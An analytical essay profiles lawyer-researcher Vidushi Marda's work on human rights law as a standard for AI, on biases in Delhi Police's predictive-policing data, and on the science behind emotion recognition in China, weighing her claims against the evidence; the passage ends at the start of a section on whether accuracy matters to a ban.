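# Vidushi Marda on AI, human rights and policing

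## Human rights law as the standard for AI, 2017–2019

Vidushi Marda is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how governments and companies use artificial intelligence and how this affects civil liberties. She holds a law degree from Christ University in Bengaluru and worked early in her career on privacy, network neutrality and online expression at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. By August 2018, when she gave an interview to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Forum Q&A* (2018), she was a digital programme officer at ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London. A later profile, the Social Science Research Council's *Vidushi Marda*, lists her as a senior programme officer leading ARTICLE 19's research on machine learning. It also lists a post at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American foreign-policy institute, where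 she studied police use of new technology.

The Carnegie post has since ended. Marda went on to lead REAL ML with Anna Bacciarelli. Code for Science and Society, the group's fiscal sponsor, describes it as a network that helps researchers turn work on algorithmic harm into practical interventions. Her most recent affiliation is the AI Collaborative, a US non-profit that the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Collaborative* (2025) dates to 2023. These organisations publish few dates for her posts, so their order is more certain than the years. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Vidushi Marda*, India's Supreme Court cited her work in its ruling on the right to privacy, and a House of Lords committee on AI and the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression have also cited it.

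### How a rights claim works

ARTICLE 19, founded in 1987, is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that guarantees freedom of opinion and expression. Its approach to AI starts from human rights law. While a company's ethics principle describes how the company hopes to behave, a rights claim identifies a rights holder (a person who uses a technology or is affected by it) and a duty bearer (the government or company that deploys it). It also requires a remedy, a procedure through which the rights holder can get a wrong put right.

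Most rights, including privacy and expression, allow exceptions. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International's *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out the test for a lawful exception. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

Suppose a police force films a demonstration and runs facial recognition on everyone who walks past, to check them against a watchlist. This interferes with privacy, because the police can identify people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. It also interferes with expression, because people who expect to be identified may stay at home. Everyone in the crowd is therefore a rights holder, and the state is the duty bearer regardless of who built the software.

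The police must produce a law that permits this use; an internal memo is not enough. They must also name an aim that human rights treaties recognise, such as public order. Finding a violent suspect would pass, but keeping a record of who attends opposition rallies would not. The scanning is unnecessary if an alternative would work as well, as officers carrying a photograph of the suspect might. To be proportionate, the value of one arrest must justify scanning several thousand faces. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International hold that mass surveillance is never proportionate, and that even targeted surveillance must pass every step. Finally, anyone the software wrongly matches to a suspect needs a way to find out about the match and a body with the power to correct it.

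Accuracy is a small part of this reasoning. A system that never misidentified anyone could still lack a legal basis or cover far too many people, and an engineering audit of its error rates would not reveal either problem.

### The 2018 report with Privacy International

Privacy International, a London organisation that campaigns and litigates against surveillance, published the report jointly with ARTICLE 19 in April 2018. Dean Jackson, in *Forum Q&A*, introduces Marda as its primary author. The report deals with machine learning already in use. The two organisations thought human-level general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. That forecast has aged badly, but little else in the report depends on it.

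Their account of profiling begins with software that sorts, scores and ranks people, often without their knowledge. The scores help decide who gets credit, a job or a home, and in 2016 IBM promoted AI as a way to separate "genuine" refugees from other migrants. The privacy problem is partly that people cannot appeal against a use of their data that they don't know about. In the interview with Jackson, Marda described a person who uses Facebook one day and applies for a loan the next, with no way of knowing whether the Facebook data affected the loan decision.

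Inference raises a harder legal problem because privacy statutes often protect only some categories of information, such as medical records, and machine learning can derive the protected facts from unprotected data, such as a health condition from browsing history or card purchases. The same techniques weaken the legal distinction between personal and anonymous data. The report cites French researchers who in 2015 could re-identify 75% of the phone users in a dataset from two of each user's apps, and 95% from four. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect a month after the report appeared, treats predictions about a person as profiling, but its restriction on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine. Data protection laws also frequently exempt national security, which covers much of the surveillance that most worried the two organisations.

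Some of the technical evidence is thin. The report states that machine learning could identify about 69% of protesters despite caps and scarves, but its footnote leads to a newspaper article about a Russian face-search app. It also relies on one 2011 paper to state that software can predict confidence or sadness from how a person types. Marda was more careful in the interview, referring to applications that "claim" to predict mood. By 2021, ARTICLE 19 was disputing the science behind emotion recognition altogether.

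The report is more persuasive on automated moderation because it explains the incentives. Governments press platforms to remove extremist or hateful posts. Platforms respond with large-scale filters that err toward removal, because wrongly leaving a post up harms them more than wrongly taking one down. A filter trained on standard usage may remove slang or dialect that minority groups use among themselves. Users who notice the removals start to censor themselves. A user who wants to challenge a removal in court can usually rely only on the contract with the platform, must show that its terms are unfair, and may find that it requires the dispute to be heard in California.

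Even so, the report's recommendations are mild. It recommends that states review whether their existing laws are adequate, and that states and companies treat international human rights standards as a minimum, identify which AI systems are "human rights critical", and give civil society a real part in writing technical standards. It also recommends that civil society groups collect case studies from around the world and build coalitions. The report calls for no bans, and the organisations say they support AI that complies with human rights. In the interview a few months later, Marda went a little further and wanted people to ask whether a technique works, and whether it should be used at all, before arguing about how to govern it.

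Others in the human rights system soon adopted the framing. As UN Special Rapporteur, David Kaye (2018) addressed the same subject in his report to the General Assembly, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, with the same emphasis on expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Companies were mostly writing ethics principles instead.

### The case against relying on ethics and technical fairness

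ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) is a reply to those principles. The paper names no author, so its argument is attributed here to the organisation, but it cites two of Marda's signed articles, one of them for the point that an accurate output can still lead to an unfair result for the people affected. It criticises two approaches that dominated the debate at the time, ethics codes and the technical field known as FAT (fairness, accountability and transparency), on the grounds that neither establishes who owes what to whom, or what happens when a system fails the people it affects.

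Google is the paper's main example. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department to improve drone targeting with AI, and the company responded by publishing AI principles and promising not to build certain technologies. ARTICLE 19 objected that Google had not disclosed how far it applied the principles in its work. In 2019 Google appointed an ethics board that included members whose views conflicted with the principles, then dissolved it within days after a public outcry. Google did change course both times, and the paper's notes cite a BBC story about its decision to end the Pentagon project. But it was staff and the press who held Google to account, and neither had a right to be heard the next time.

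In February 2025, Google rewrote its principles and dropped the list of applications it had pledged not to pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It kept a general reference to international law and human rights. Google could make this change without anyone's consent, which supports ARTICLE 19's complaint that the principles created no obligation. The pledge may still have had some effect during the six and a half years it stood. It is also unclear whether human rights law would have prevented the revision, since no human rights treaty forbids a company from selling AI to an army.

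The ARTICLE 19 paper also argues that codes fail inside engineering teams. It cites an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. According to the paper, engineers were told to consider the code while they developed new products, with no "observed effect" on their work. That overstates the experiment, in which McNamara's team gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short written dilemmas. Those told to consider the code answered much as the others did. This is good evidence that reading a code does little to change how people judge written dilemmas, but the experiment didn't measure what engineers build, and it doesn't show whether codes work when an employer backs them with reviews or sanctions.

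Before the Myanmar military's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, Facebook was automatically removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur for Rohingya Muslims, according to ARTICLE 19. The filter was well intentioned but ignored context, so it caught people discussing the slur, its history and ways to counter it, while people who wanted to use it as an insult changed the spelling. ARTICLE 19 mentions substantial evidence gathered by local activists but cites no source and gives no count of posts, so the scale is unknown. Facebook acknowledged in June 2017 that it had had trouble enforcing its rule on the word correctly. A human rights analysis would have identified the problem in advance, because a blanket ban that silences critics of a slur without stopping its abusive use is hard to defend as necessary.

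ARTICLE 19 is less critical of technical fairness work, which it values and wants rights advocates to learn from, but it thinks such work can solve the wrong problem. Campaigners had pressed IBM and Amazon to make facial recognition equally accurate across racial groups. Equal accuracy could leave minorities who already live under heavy surveillance worse off, because cameras would recognise them more reliably. The paper also cites New York City's task force on automated decisions, which had principles of equity and included leading researchers. A year after its creation, the task force could not do its job because it had no power to investigate the systems the city was using.

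The New York example supports only part of the argument. The task force had no legal power to inspect, and a city council could grant that power without mentioning human rights. The paper's best-supported claim is that AI governance needs enforcement. Its case for human rights law in particular rests on other grounds: the law already exists, it applies across borders, and courts have spent decades interpreting it.

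### Rights in technical standards

Part of the effort went into the bodies that write engineering specifications. A phone looking for a Wi-Fi network broadcasts a hardware address. If the address never changes, anyone with a few receivers can follow the phone, and the person carrying it, around a city. Engineers decide in a standards meeting whether the address changes, years before any court considers the issue, and every compatible device then ships with that design. Marda gave Jackson an example from AI. Governments use sentiment analysis to gauge the public mood on social media. If the designer tells the software to look for a name, a religion or a race, that settles a question about discrimination before the system has collected any data.

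ARTICLE 19 had worked since 2014 to get human rights into the founding documents of three technical bodies: ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names; the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols; and the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard. ARTICLE 19 co-chaired several working groups in the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems and advised the Task Force on using AI to manage networks. It also joined the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by large technology companies. Marda's part of this work was at ICANN and the IEEE.

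ICANN added respect for human rights to its bylaws in 2016, but specified that this created no duties beyond existing law. In 2017 a research group attached to the Internet Engineering Task Force published guidance on human rights for protocol designers, co-written by an ARTICLE 19 staff member. The IEEE made human rights the first principle of its 2019 guidelines on ethical design. Many other people worked on these texts, and engineers are free to ignore all three. There is little evidence that the texts changed any particular AI system, and ARTICLE 19 had raised a similar objection to corporate ethics codes.

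### Speed, companies and trade-offs

The usual objections to the rights-based approach are that the law is slow, binds states far more tightly than firms, and does not settle the hard trade-offs. Marda conceded the point about speed in 2018, telling Jackson that technology moves much faster than law and that society will never catch up through court rulings and fines. Her solution was to build respect for rights into the technology from the start, which explains the interest in standards. Relying on standards also makes the approach depend on voluntary bodies where it was supposed to be binding.

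The point about companies is stronger. The treaties bind states, so the 2018 report frames its privacy test around cases where states develop or use AI. For business, ARTICLE 19 relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect rights wherever they operate. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue under them. The 2019 paper proposes a remedy for unenforceable pledges, but its first recommendation to industry is another pledge, to affirm its commitment to the Guiding Principles. The approach is strongest where a government buys or runs the system, because a state cannot contract out of its obligations, or where a national statute turns the right into a rule for companies, as European data protection law does.

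ARTICLE 19 maintains that case law on permissible restrictions can guide trade-offs such as the one between fairness and accuracy, but it works through no example. Some of these conflicts are mathematical. The paper itself cites a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. A court cannot make those definitions compatible, but the proportionality test can require whoever deploys the score to justify their chosen definition in front of the people affected by its errors. This is useful, though far from settling which error rate is acceptable.

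All of this also depends on somebody knowing what a given system does. Marda told Jackson that a lack of evidence was one of the first problems to come up in meetings with governments, companies and other campaigners. People might worry about AI in Malaysia, but they could do very little without knowing exactly how an agency had used it. In her next major project, on the Delhi police, Marda tried to get that kind of evidence from inside an institution.

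## Police data and prediction in Delhi, 2018–2026

In *Artificial intelligence policy in India* (2018), a paper in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Marda divides the deployment of machine learning into three stages where problems can arise: data, model and application. Indian policy at the time promoted AI for economic growth and left its risks for later. Marda argues that officials should consider the technical limits while they are still writing policy, and applies the three stages to problems in several Indian sectors.

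A hotspot map used to plan patrols illustrates each stage. The data depend on which crimes victims report and which reports the police write down. At the model stage, someone decides what the software should predict, usually the next recorded crime, because unrecorded crimes aren't in the data. A test of forecasting accuracy covers only this stage. At the application stage, officers decide what to do at the marked spot, such as getting a street light repaired or searching every young man who walks past.

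### The fieldwork inside Delhi Police

In December 2015 Delhi Police and a research institute of India's space agency agreed to build CMAPS, the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System. Officers in every police station would use it in a browser to map crimes by type and analyse them by region and frequency, according to *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, an online forum's summary of a government audit. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, an overview by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, adds that the plan included analysing suspects. It lists the inputs as calls to the emergency number 100, archived crime data and CCTNS, the database that connects India's police stations.

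Marda studied the project with Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student at Jawaharlal Nehru University. They presented "Data in New Delhi's predictive policing system" at a conference on algorithmic fairness in January 2020. Marda told Analytics India Magazine, in *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, that they had hoped for access to datasets, models and outcomes. After some time inside the institution, they turned instead to the people who create the data and the assumptions those people make. Much of their account concerns the emergency call centre and the Digital Mapping Division, where staff mapped hotspots by hand. Marda said CMAPS would be built on this manual work.

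Outsiders have few ways to examine predictive policing systems. SFLC.in reports that authorities often refuse requests about them under India's Right to Information Act, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions.

Observation and interviews can show how a call taker's judgement gets into the data, but not how often it changes a record. Narayan says her conversations with officers took place in 2017, so some practices may have changed. The research examined the data that would feed CMAPS and did not test its forecasts.

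### From an emergency call to a point on the map

Narayan published a fuller account of the fieldwork, *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal* (2020), with The Polis Project, and later a book-length ethnography, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*. Her findings can be used to trace a hypothetical call in which a woman in an unplanned settlement dials 100 and says that a man groped her and took her phone.

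The call taker writes down the main details and categorizes the call. Some of the call takers Narayan met said that people in "posh areas" never call and that people in poor areas are always fighting and asking the police to step in. They thought many harassment complaints were meant to teach a man a lesson. Police also told her that callers exaggerate, for example by always claiming that a lost wallet held a lot of cash. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that police take calls from poorer people less seriously, and that a woman's complaint often counts as legitimate only if she seems blameless, which can depend on her clothes or whether she was with a male friend. A call taker with these views could log the robbery and assault as a quarrel.

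The call also needs a location. Narayan found that call takers worked with a poor location database, which fails most often for people whose addresses follow no standard format, especially in temporary settlements. If the woman's lane has no official name, the call may be mapped to the wrong street or not mapped.

Officers in a patrol vehicle then visit and decide whether a crime took place. If one did, the local station can register a first information report, the formal complaint that opens an investigation. The woman may decide that a report isn't worth the trouble, or an officer may refuse to register it. Finally, Marda said, staff judge which offences are worth plotting on the map. The resulting dot or empty space doesn't show the decisions that several people made about the call.

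Marda and Narayan identify historical, representational and measurement bias in this process. In the usual sense of these terms, measurement bias occurs when the recorded category or location doesn't match what happened. Representational bias arises earlier, from who calls and whose calls stay in the data. Wealthy households, for example, rarely dial 100 and so barely appear. Historical bias comes from past policing that the records accurately reflect. Narayan writes that Dalit men (from castes once treated as untouchable) and Muslim men from slums are over-represented in police registers of "habitual offenders" and "bad characters". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has published an essay that traces such labels to colonial ideas about caste and warns that digitising the registers hides their origins.

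### What recording errors do to patrols

The following numbers are invented. Two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 street robberies a year. Northside is well off, and police log 600 of its robberies. In Southside, a poor settlement, call takers dismiss more complaints and lose more addresses, so police log only 300. A commander who divides 90 patrols in proportion to logged robberies gives Northside 60 and Southside 30, so Southside gets half as many patrols for the same number of robberies.

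Suppose the map also includes offences that officers discover themselves, such as public drinking or riding a scooter without papers. Officers stop people more readily in Southside and add 600 such records there, compared with 100 in Northside. Southside's total is now 900 and Northside's is 700, so the commander sends 51 patrols to Southside and 39 to Northside. The extra patrols find more minor offences, which raise Southside's count again the next year.

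The two errors can also cancel out. If officers had added 400 records of minor offences in Southside, both districts would show 700 records and the map would look fair. But police would still have failed to log 700 robberies there, and residents would still have 400 minor offences recorded against them.

CMAPS was supposed to combine emergency calls with police station records, so both errors could have entered it. Based on fieldwork, Marda says police discount calls from poor people, while Narayan concludes that crime statistics include more poor residents than rich ones. Neither measured the net effect in any neighbourhood.

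Other research supports both concerns, uneven surveillance and incomplete police data. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The use of facial recognition technology for policing in Delhi* found that police stations and cameras are unevenly spread across the city, which probably exposes some groups to more surveillance than others. In the state of Odisha, government auditors found thousands of complaints missing from CCTNS, the national database that Delhi also uses, according to Outlook India's *CAG Flags Lapses In Odisha's CCTNS*. That audit ran to March 2023 and didn't cover Delhi.

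The American evidence is more detailed. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined thirteen jurisdictions that used or developed predictive tools while under official scrutiny for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. They found that in Chicago, data from that period went directly into the city's predictive system. This shows that tainted records can reach a model, but not how much they change its output. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) examines the output by simulating policing in Baltimore. Feedback loops concentrated police in certain places, as in earlier work on other cities, but the results contradicted the common assumption that the bias always runs against Black neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios. Researchers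 therefore need to measure the direction and size of the bias in each city, and nobody has published such a measurement for Delhi.

### Abandonment or better data

When Analytics India Magazine asked Marda whether governments should ban predictive policing, she said that optimising it was not worth pursuing. She wanted police to abandon the idea and adopt "more thoughtful and deliberate policing practices". She reasoned that prediction treats the past as a guide to the future, while police records give an inaccurate account of an unfair past. Some American cities have reached the same conclusion. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles police dropped the crime forecasting system PredPol in spring 2020, after years of criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted to ban it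 in January 2021.

Several of the Delhi findings, taken alone, support a more modest response. A better address database would map more calls to the right location. Supervisors could listen to recorded calls and check the categories. A survey of residents about crimes they had suffered, reported or not, would help analysts estimate how much crime the police miss in each area and correct the map. These are ordinary fixes, though none would be easy for a force that doubts many of the people who call it.

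The stronger evidence for Marda's position is how officers read the maps. One policeman told Narayan that illegal immigrants and "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime. When he brought out maps of the previous days, she pointed out that those areas looked free of crime. He answered that the residents had nothing at home to steal, robbed richer areas and wanted to keep the police away from their own. Narayan found that officers treated a low count in such places as an aberration and even a small rise as confirmation of their beliefs. More accurate data would do little to change such beliefs.

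But the same episode is also a reason not to abandon mapping, because the officer was more biased than the map. Without mapping, Delhi Police would still have to decide where to send patrols, and this officer's opinion would carry more weight. In the interview, Marda's remedy is to change how police attribute criminality to people and communities, which is necessary whether or not the force makes predictions.

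The findings establish that recorded crime in Delhi is an unsafe measure of actual crime, and that police should not base forecasts on it until someone has measured the gap between the two. The case for abandoning such forecasts also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the human rights-based approach, the state must show that an interference with rights is necessary, so unmeasured bias counts against the police. That is a good reason to stop using such a system until the evidence exists. Marda goes further and rejects the idea of predictive policing itself, but the Delhi study is too narrow to support that conclusion.

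### The 2026 hotspot model

Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) take a much more favourable view of prediction. For *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, they worked with Delhi Police to forecast snatchings and robberies. Sriram and Sinha are at the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, and Choudhary is a retired police officer.

Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped hill on the map at the site of each past call and adds the hills together. The highest ground is where the model expects the next calls. In simplified form, the forecast for place *s* at time of day *t* is:

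*f*(*s*, *t*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (1/*n*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *K*(*s* − *s*ᵢⱼ) × *T*(*t* − *t*ᵢⱼ)

Here *i* runs over the past 52 weeks, *n*ᵢ is the number of calls in week *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ and *t*ᵢⱼ are the place and time of the *j*-th call in that week. *K* shrinks with distance, and *T* shrinks with the gap between times of day, measured around the clock so that 11:30 pm is close to 12:30 am. The weights *w*ᵢ sum to one and let some weeks count more than others. The model estimates the weights and the width of the hills from the data, and the hills are narrower where calls are dense.

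The researchers used calls from October 2019 to March 2021, divided Delhi into 36,263 boxes about 200 metres square, and forecast 25 successive weeks. The fifth of the city that the model ranked highest contained 75 to 80% of the following week's calls, depending on the time of day. A simpler map, also based on a year of calls, captured 68 to 75%, so the model improved on it by 2 to 9 percentage points. The result was consistent from week to week, even though the data included a Covid lockdown.

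A fifth of Delhi is still almost 300 square kilometres. Part of the score probably comes from distinguishing busy districts from quiet ones, since one outlying police station had only three events in ten weeks. Sriram and colleagues stress that hotspots move and that patrols should move with them, and they dispute patrol officers' view that 70 to 75% of locations stay the same. But in their own figures, about 90% of the boxes in the top band stayed there from one update to the next.

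The forecasts match later calls, but police processed those calls in the same way as the earlier ones. In the invented example, a model trained on 600 logged robberies in Northside and 300 in Southside would forecast twice as many in Northside. If police logged the same proportions the next year, the model would score almost perfectly, even though the two districts had equal crime. An accuracy score computed from these records is therefore not evidence against Marda and Narayan's objection.

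The study avoids part of the problem by using calls to the police, which bypass most of the decisions made at the station. According to police sources it cites, fewer than 15% of calls about street crime become formal complaints. Because victims make the calls, patrols cannot inflate the count with offences they find themselves. A British study, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), associates feedback loops with systems that use more than reported crime. It also lists differences in how people report crime as a weakness of hotspot mapping. The Delhi data still have that weakness, and they still depend on the judgement of the officers who verify each call. Sriram and colleagues acknowledge that distrust may keep people from reporting crime, but they leave the matter to future research.

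Addresses remain a problem too. About 60% of the records had coordinates, and the researchers derived the rest from typed descriptions that mixed English and Hindi. They then discarded 5,295 of 51,230 calls, about 10%, because the location was missing or implausible. Narayan feared that calls like these would vanish from the map, but the paper doesn't break them down by neighbourhood. The check was also loose, accepting any point within five kilometres of the police station. The hills in the final week's model typically spread roughly 50 to 120 metres, so a call placed a kilometre from the true site would pass the check and mark the wrong streets as dangerous.

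The paper also proposes adding officers' own forecasts through eBeat Book, an app that patrols already carry. To test this, the researchers took the true sites of future crimes, shifted them at random by up to a kilometre, and treated the results as expert tips. Accuracy rose by at most about 4%, and only when the tips covered half of the future crimes and were accurate to within 100 metres. The simulation did not account for officers' prejudices. Real officers told the researchers that they look out for suspicious individuals, and the officer who blamed "Muslim areas" could mark those areas in the app.

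The study did not test whether sending patrols to the predicted spots would reduce crime, or how it would affect the people who live there.

### What Delhi Police use now, and the law

CMAPS seems to have achieved little. It was due by December 2018, but the auditors found it unfinished and working poorly. According to *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, they said its planned objectives had been abandoned and questioned its usefulness. A 2021 London School of Economics blog post counts Delhi among the places with a "full-fledged" predictive policing system, but the audit is better evidence because the auditors had access to the project.

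A simpler tool, CMap, does affect patrols. The head of the police control room told Sriram and colleagues that it maps call density from the past year and is updated every month. District commanders adjust the list of busy places, and the control room uses the result to position many of its 802 vehicles. Sriram and colleagues don't say whether CMap is related to the similarly named CMAPS. Patrol officers said they use no predictive tools, but a map of past calls used to decide where vehicles wait is a basic forecast. Abandoning predictive policing in Marda's sense would presumably mean giving it up.

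Other states have gone further in collecting data. According to the LSE post, police in Hyderabad use a database of family, biometric and bank details to judge who is likely to commit crimes. SFLC.in describes cameras in many cities that use AI to detect loitering or unusual movement and raise an alert. In Odisha, a new command centre failed to detect a deadly crush at a religious festival, and investigators found that only 123 of its 275 cameras worked. In 2018, a court in Delhi allowed police to use facial recognition to trace missing children, and police later used it to screen crowds at protests.

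India has no statute specifically on predictive policing. The Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment sets much the same test as human rights law but also requires safeguards against abuse. According to the LSE post, predictive policing fails nearly every part of that test. The post also cites a Delhi High Court ruling that a policy can be neutral on paper and still discriminate unlawfully, which could support a challenge to a biased map. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 offers less help. SFLC.in points out that Section 17 lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as public order, and that the Act gives people no right to object to an automated decision or have a human review it.

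A claimant would also need to know how the system works, which is difficult because the information requests were refused. A public interest petition already before the Telangana High Court challenges a police app that lets officers on patrol photograph people and run their faces through criminal databases.

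## Emotion recognition and the case for a ban, 2021–2026

After the Delhi study, Marda worked on emotion recognition, technology that purportedly infers a person's inner state from the face, voice, body or other signals. She and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market. ARTICLE 19 called for a worldwide ban on the technology, including its design, a broader demand than Marda's in Delhi, where she had wanted police to abandon one way of using data.

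### From a face to a label

*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a system that Google built for research. Software finds a face in a video and follows it from frame to frame. One neural network reduces each frame to numbers that describe the visible features, and another tracks how those numbers change during the clip. The output is a score for each expression on a fixed list. A voice system works in much the same way, using pitch, loudness and rhythm instead of facial features.

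The network learned from video clips that Google's annotators had labelled with any of 28 expressions they saw. The annotators received no training or definitions, because the researchers wanted an average person's reading of the face. Their labels didn't record what the people in the videos felt, so the network learned only to predict what a viewer would call an expression.

Commercial systems usually present the label as the person's emotion. According to ARTICLE 19, this assumes that outward expression reveals inner emotion, and that emotions fall into distinct kinds which people express alike everywhere. ARTICLE 19 traces both assumptions to the psychologist Paul Ekman's work from the 1960s. If expression is a poor guide to feeling, software can identify every scowl correctly and still be wrong about who is angry. If expressions vary between cultures, software that performs well on the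 people in its training data may misjudge others.

### What the report found in China

Marda and Ahmed examined 27 companies. A Chinese business directory listed 19 firms under emotion recognition, and eight of those sold products for policing, driving or schools. News and academic articles about the eight led them to 19 more companies. Their other material came from Chinese academic databases, news searches and company websites.

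Ten of the companies sold their systems to police and other security bodies, mostly to pick out suspicious people in crowds or to help question suspects. A local news story credited Alpha Hawkeye's system at Yiwu railway station with catching 153 "criminals" in a year, but the offence in the story's headline was possession of two identity cards. Xinktech's interrogation system, Lingshi, tracks 68 points on the face and sorts expressions into eight emotions. Police officers helped the company label more than 2,000 hours of video. A start-up called Miaodong said its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% after police shared recordings of interrogations. If the correct answers are officers' opinions of suspects, such a figure measures agreement with the police, a weakness it would share with Delhi's crime forecasts.

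Emotion recognition products for cars look milder. When a reporter tried Great Wall Motors' VV7, the car's software classed the reporter as angry and played more up-tempo music. The insurer Ping An has demonstrated a system that predicts driving risk from small facial movements, so a safety camera might affect someone's insurance. Companies tend to sell emotion recognition and fatigue detection as one product.

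The best-documented case is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which in May 2018 introduced a Hikvision system that scanned students' faces every 30 seconds for seven emotions and six behaviours, then graded the students A, B or C. One student no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. Others found that staring straight ahead made the system classify them as focused, and some noticed attentive classmates getting a C. In spring 2019, the vice principal announced that the school had stopped assessing facial expressions, although the cameras still detected heads resting on desks. In an interview for Costigan's *AI-based emotion recognition tech* (2021), Ahmed said the suspension followed complaints.

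These sources are good evidence of what companies promised and how officials justified buying the technology, but much weaker evidence of how it was used. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their customer base and their accuracy, and the researchers chose firms partly because material about them was available, so the 27 firms are not a representative sample. ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that it could not establish whether Alpha Hawkeye's trials at stations and airports used emotion recognition or only face recognition, or whether Miaodong was still in business. Lenovo had sold education technology to more than a dozen provinces, but the researchers told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that it was unclear how many had deployed the systems. In Delhi, by contrast, Marda and Narayan had talked to the people who produced the data.

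Global Times' *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, called the report slander but partly confirmed it. It quoted Ma Ai, who directs a criminal psychology research centre, as saying that five or six Chinese prisons used the technology. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that another company in the study, Taigusys, had systems in prisons, schools and care homes.

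### How much a face reveals

ARTICLE 19 calls the technology pseudoscientific and says that scientists have discredited its assumptions for decades. The most thorough review it relies on, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), is more measured. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but still not very often. A pooled analysis of 76 studies, cited in the review, found the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match.

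A suspect or a traveller has more to fear from the opposite error, in which someone shows the expression without feeling the emotion. Most studies don't report how often this happens. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 travellers are angry and that 22% of them, or 11, scowl. If one in ten of the other 950 also scowls, from concentration or a headache, that adds 95. A camera that detected scowls perfectly would flag 106 people, of whom only about one in ten would be angry. The 22% comes from the research and the other figures are invented, but the example shows why better cameras don't solve the problem.

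Developers often answer that bodily signals are harder to fake. Shi Yuanqing, who runs the Shenzhen company Cmcross, told the Global Times that muscle tremors, heart rate and blood pressure make recognition more objective because people cannot control them. A sensor may measure a pulse accurately, but Barrett and colleagues report that pooled studies have found no reliable link between any emotion category and a specific set of bodily changes. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Companies continue to build on these signals. TechNode's *The rise of emotion AI* (2026) profiles a Shenzhen firm that infers emotion from heart rhythms and is exploring uses in education and high-risk industries.

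The evidence on whether people express emotions alike supports the industry more than ARTICLE 19 allows. Cowen and Prasad report an analysis of six million videos from 144 countries, in which 16 expressions occurred in similar situations around the world. Faces that people associate with awe, for example, appeared more often in videos of fireworks. About 70% of the links between expression and situation were common to the 12 regions studied. ZME Science notes that English speakers in India supplied the labels, so the categories may reflect how they see emotions, but that alone would not produce the same link with fireworks in every region. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that the way people produce expressions is largely universal, with some cultural variation. In one of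 those experiments, Japanese students, unlike American students, smiled to mask their feelings when a high-status experimenter was in the room, and a police interview would give anyone a similar reason to do so.

These regularities hold for averages, but the products judge individuals. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, but individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could use this method to learn whether audiences enjoy a scene, but an interrogator needs to know what one particular suspect feels.

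Recent systems still often misread individuals' emotions. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), a facial module matched what users said they felt about 24% of the time. It mistook concentration for anger or disgust in people who said they were enjoying themselves. A language model that analysed their words matched 45% of the time. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a face labelled sad, which one model classified as surprised and two as neutral. The label may be no more accurate than the models' answers, since Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) that research has relied on posed faces and confused how an expression looks with what the person feels.

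Stronger models will probably match human labels more closely. They can't read a feeling from a face that doesn't show it, but they can combine facial expressions with words and circumstances, as people do. An objection to emotion recognition based entirely on its failures could therefore weaken over time.

### Whether accuracy matters to the case for a ban

ARTICLE 19 argues that emotion recognition does not work and that it would violate human rights even if it did. Its report does not separate the two claims, and its argument about each right depends on them differently.

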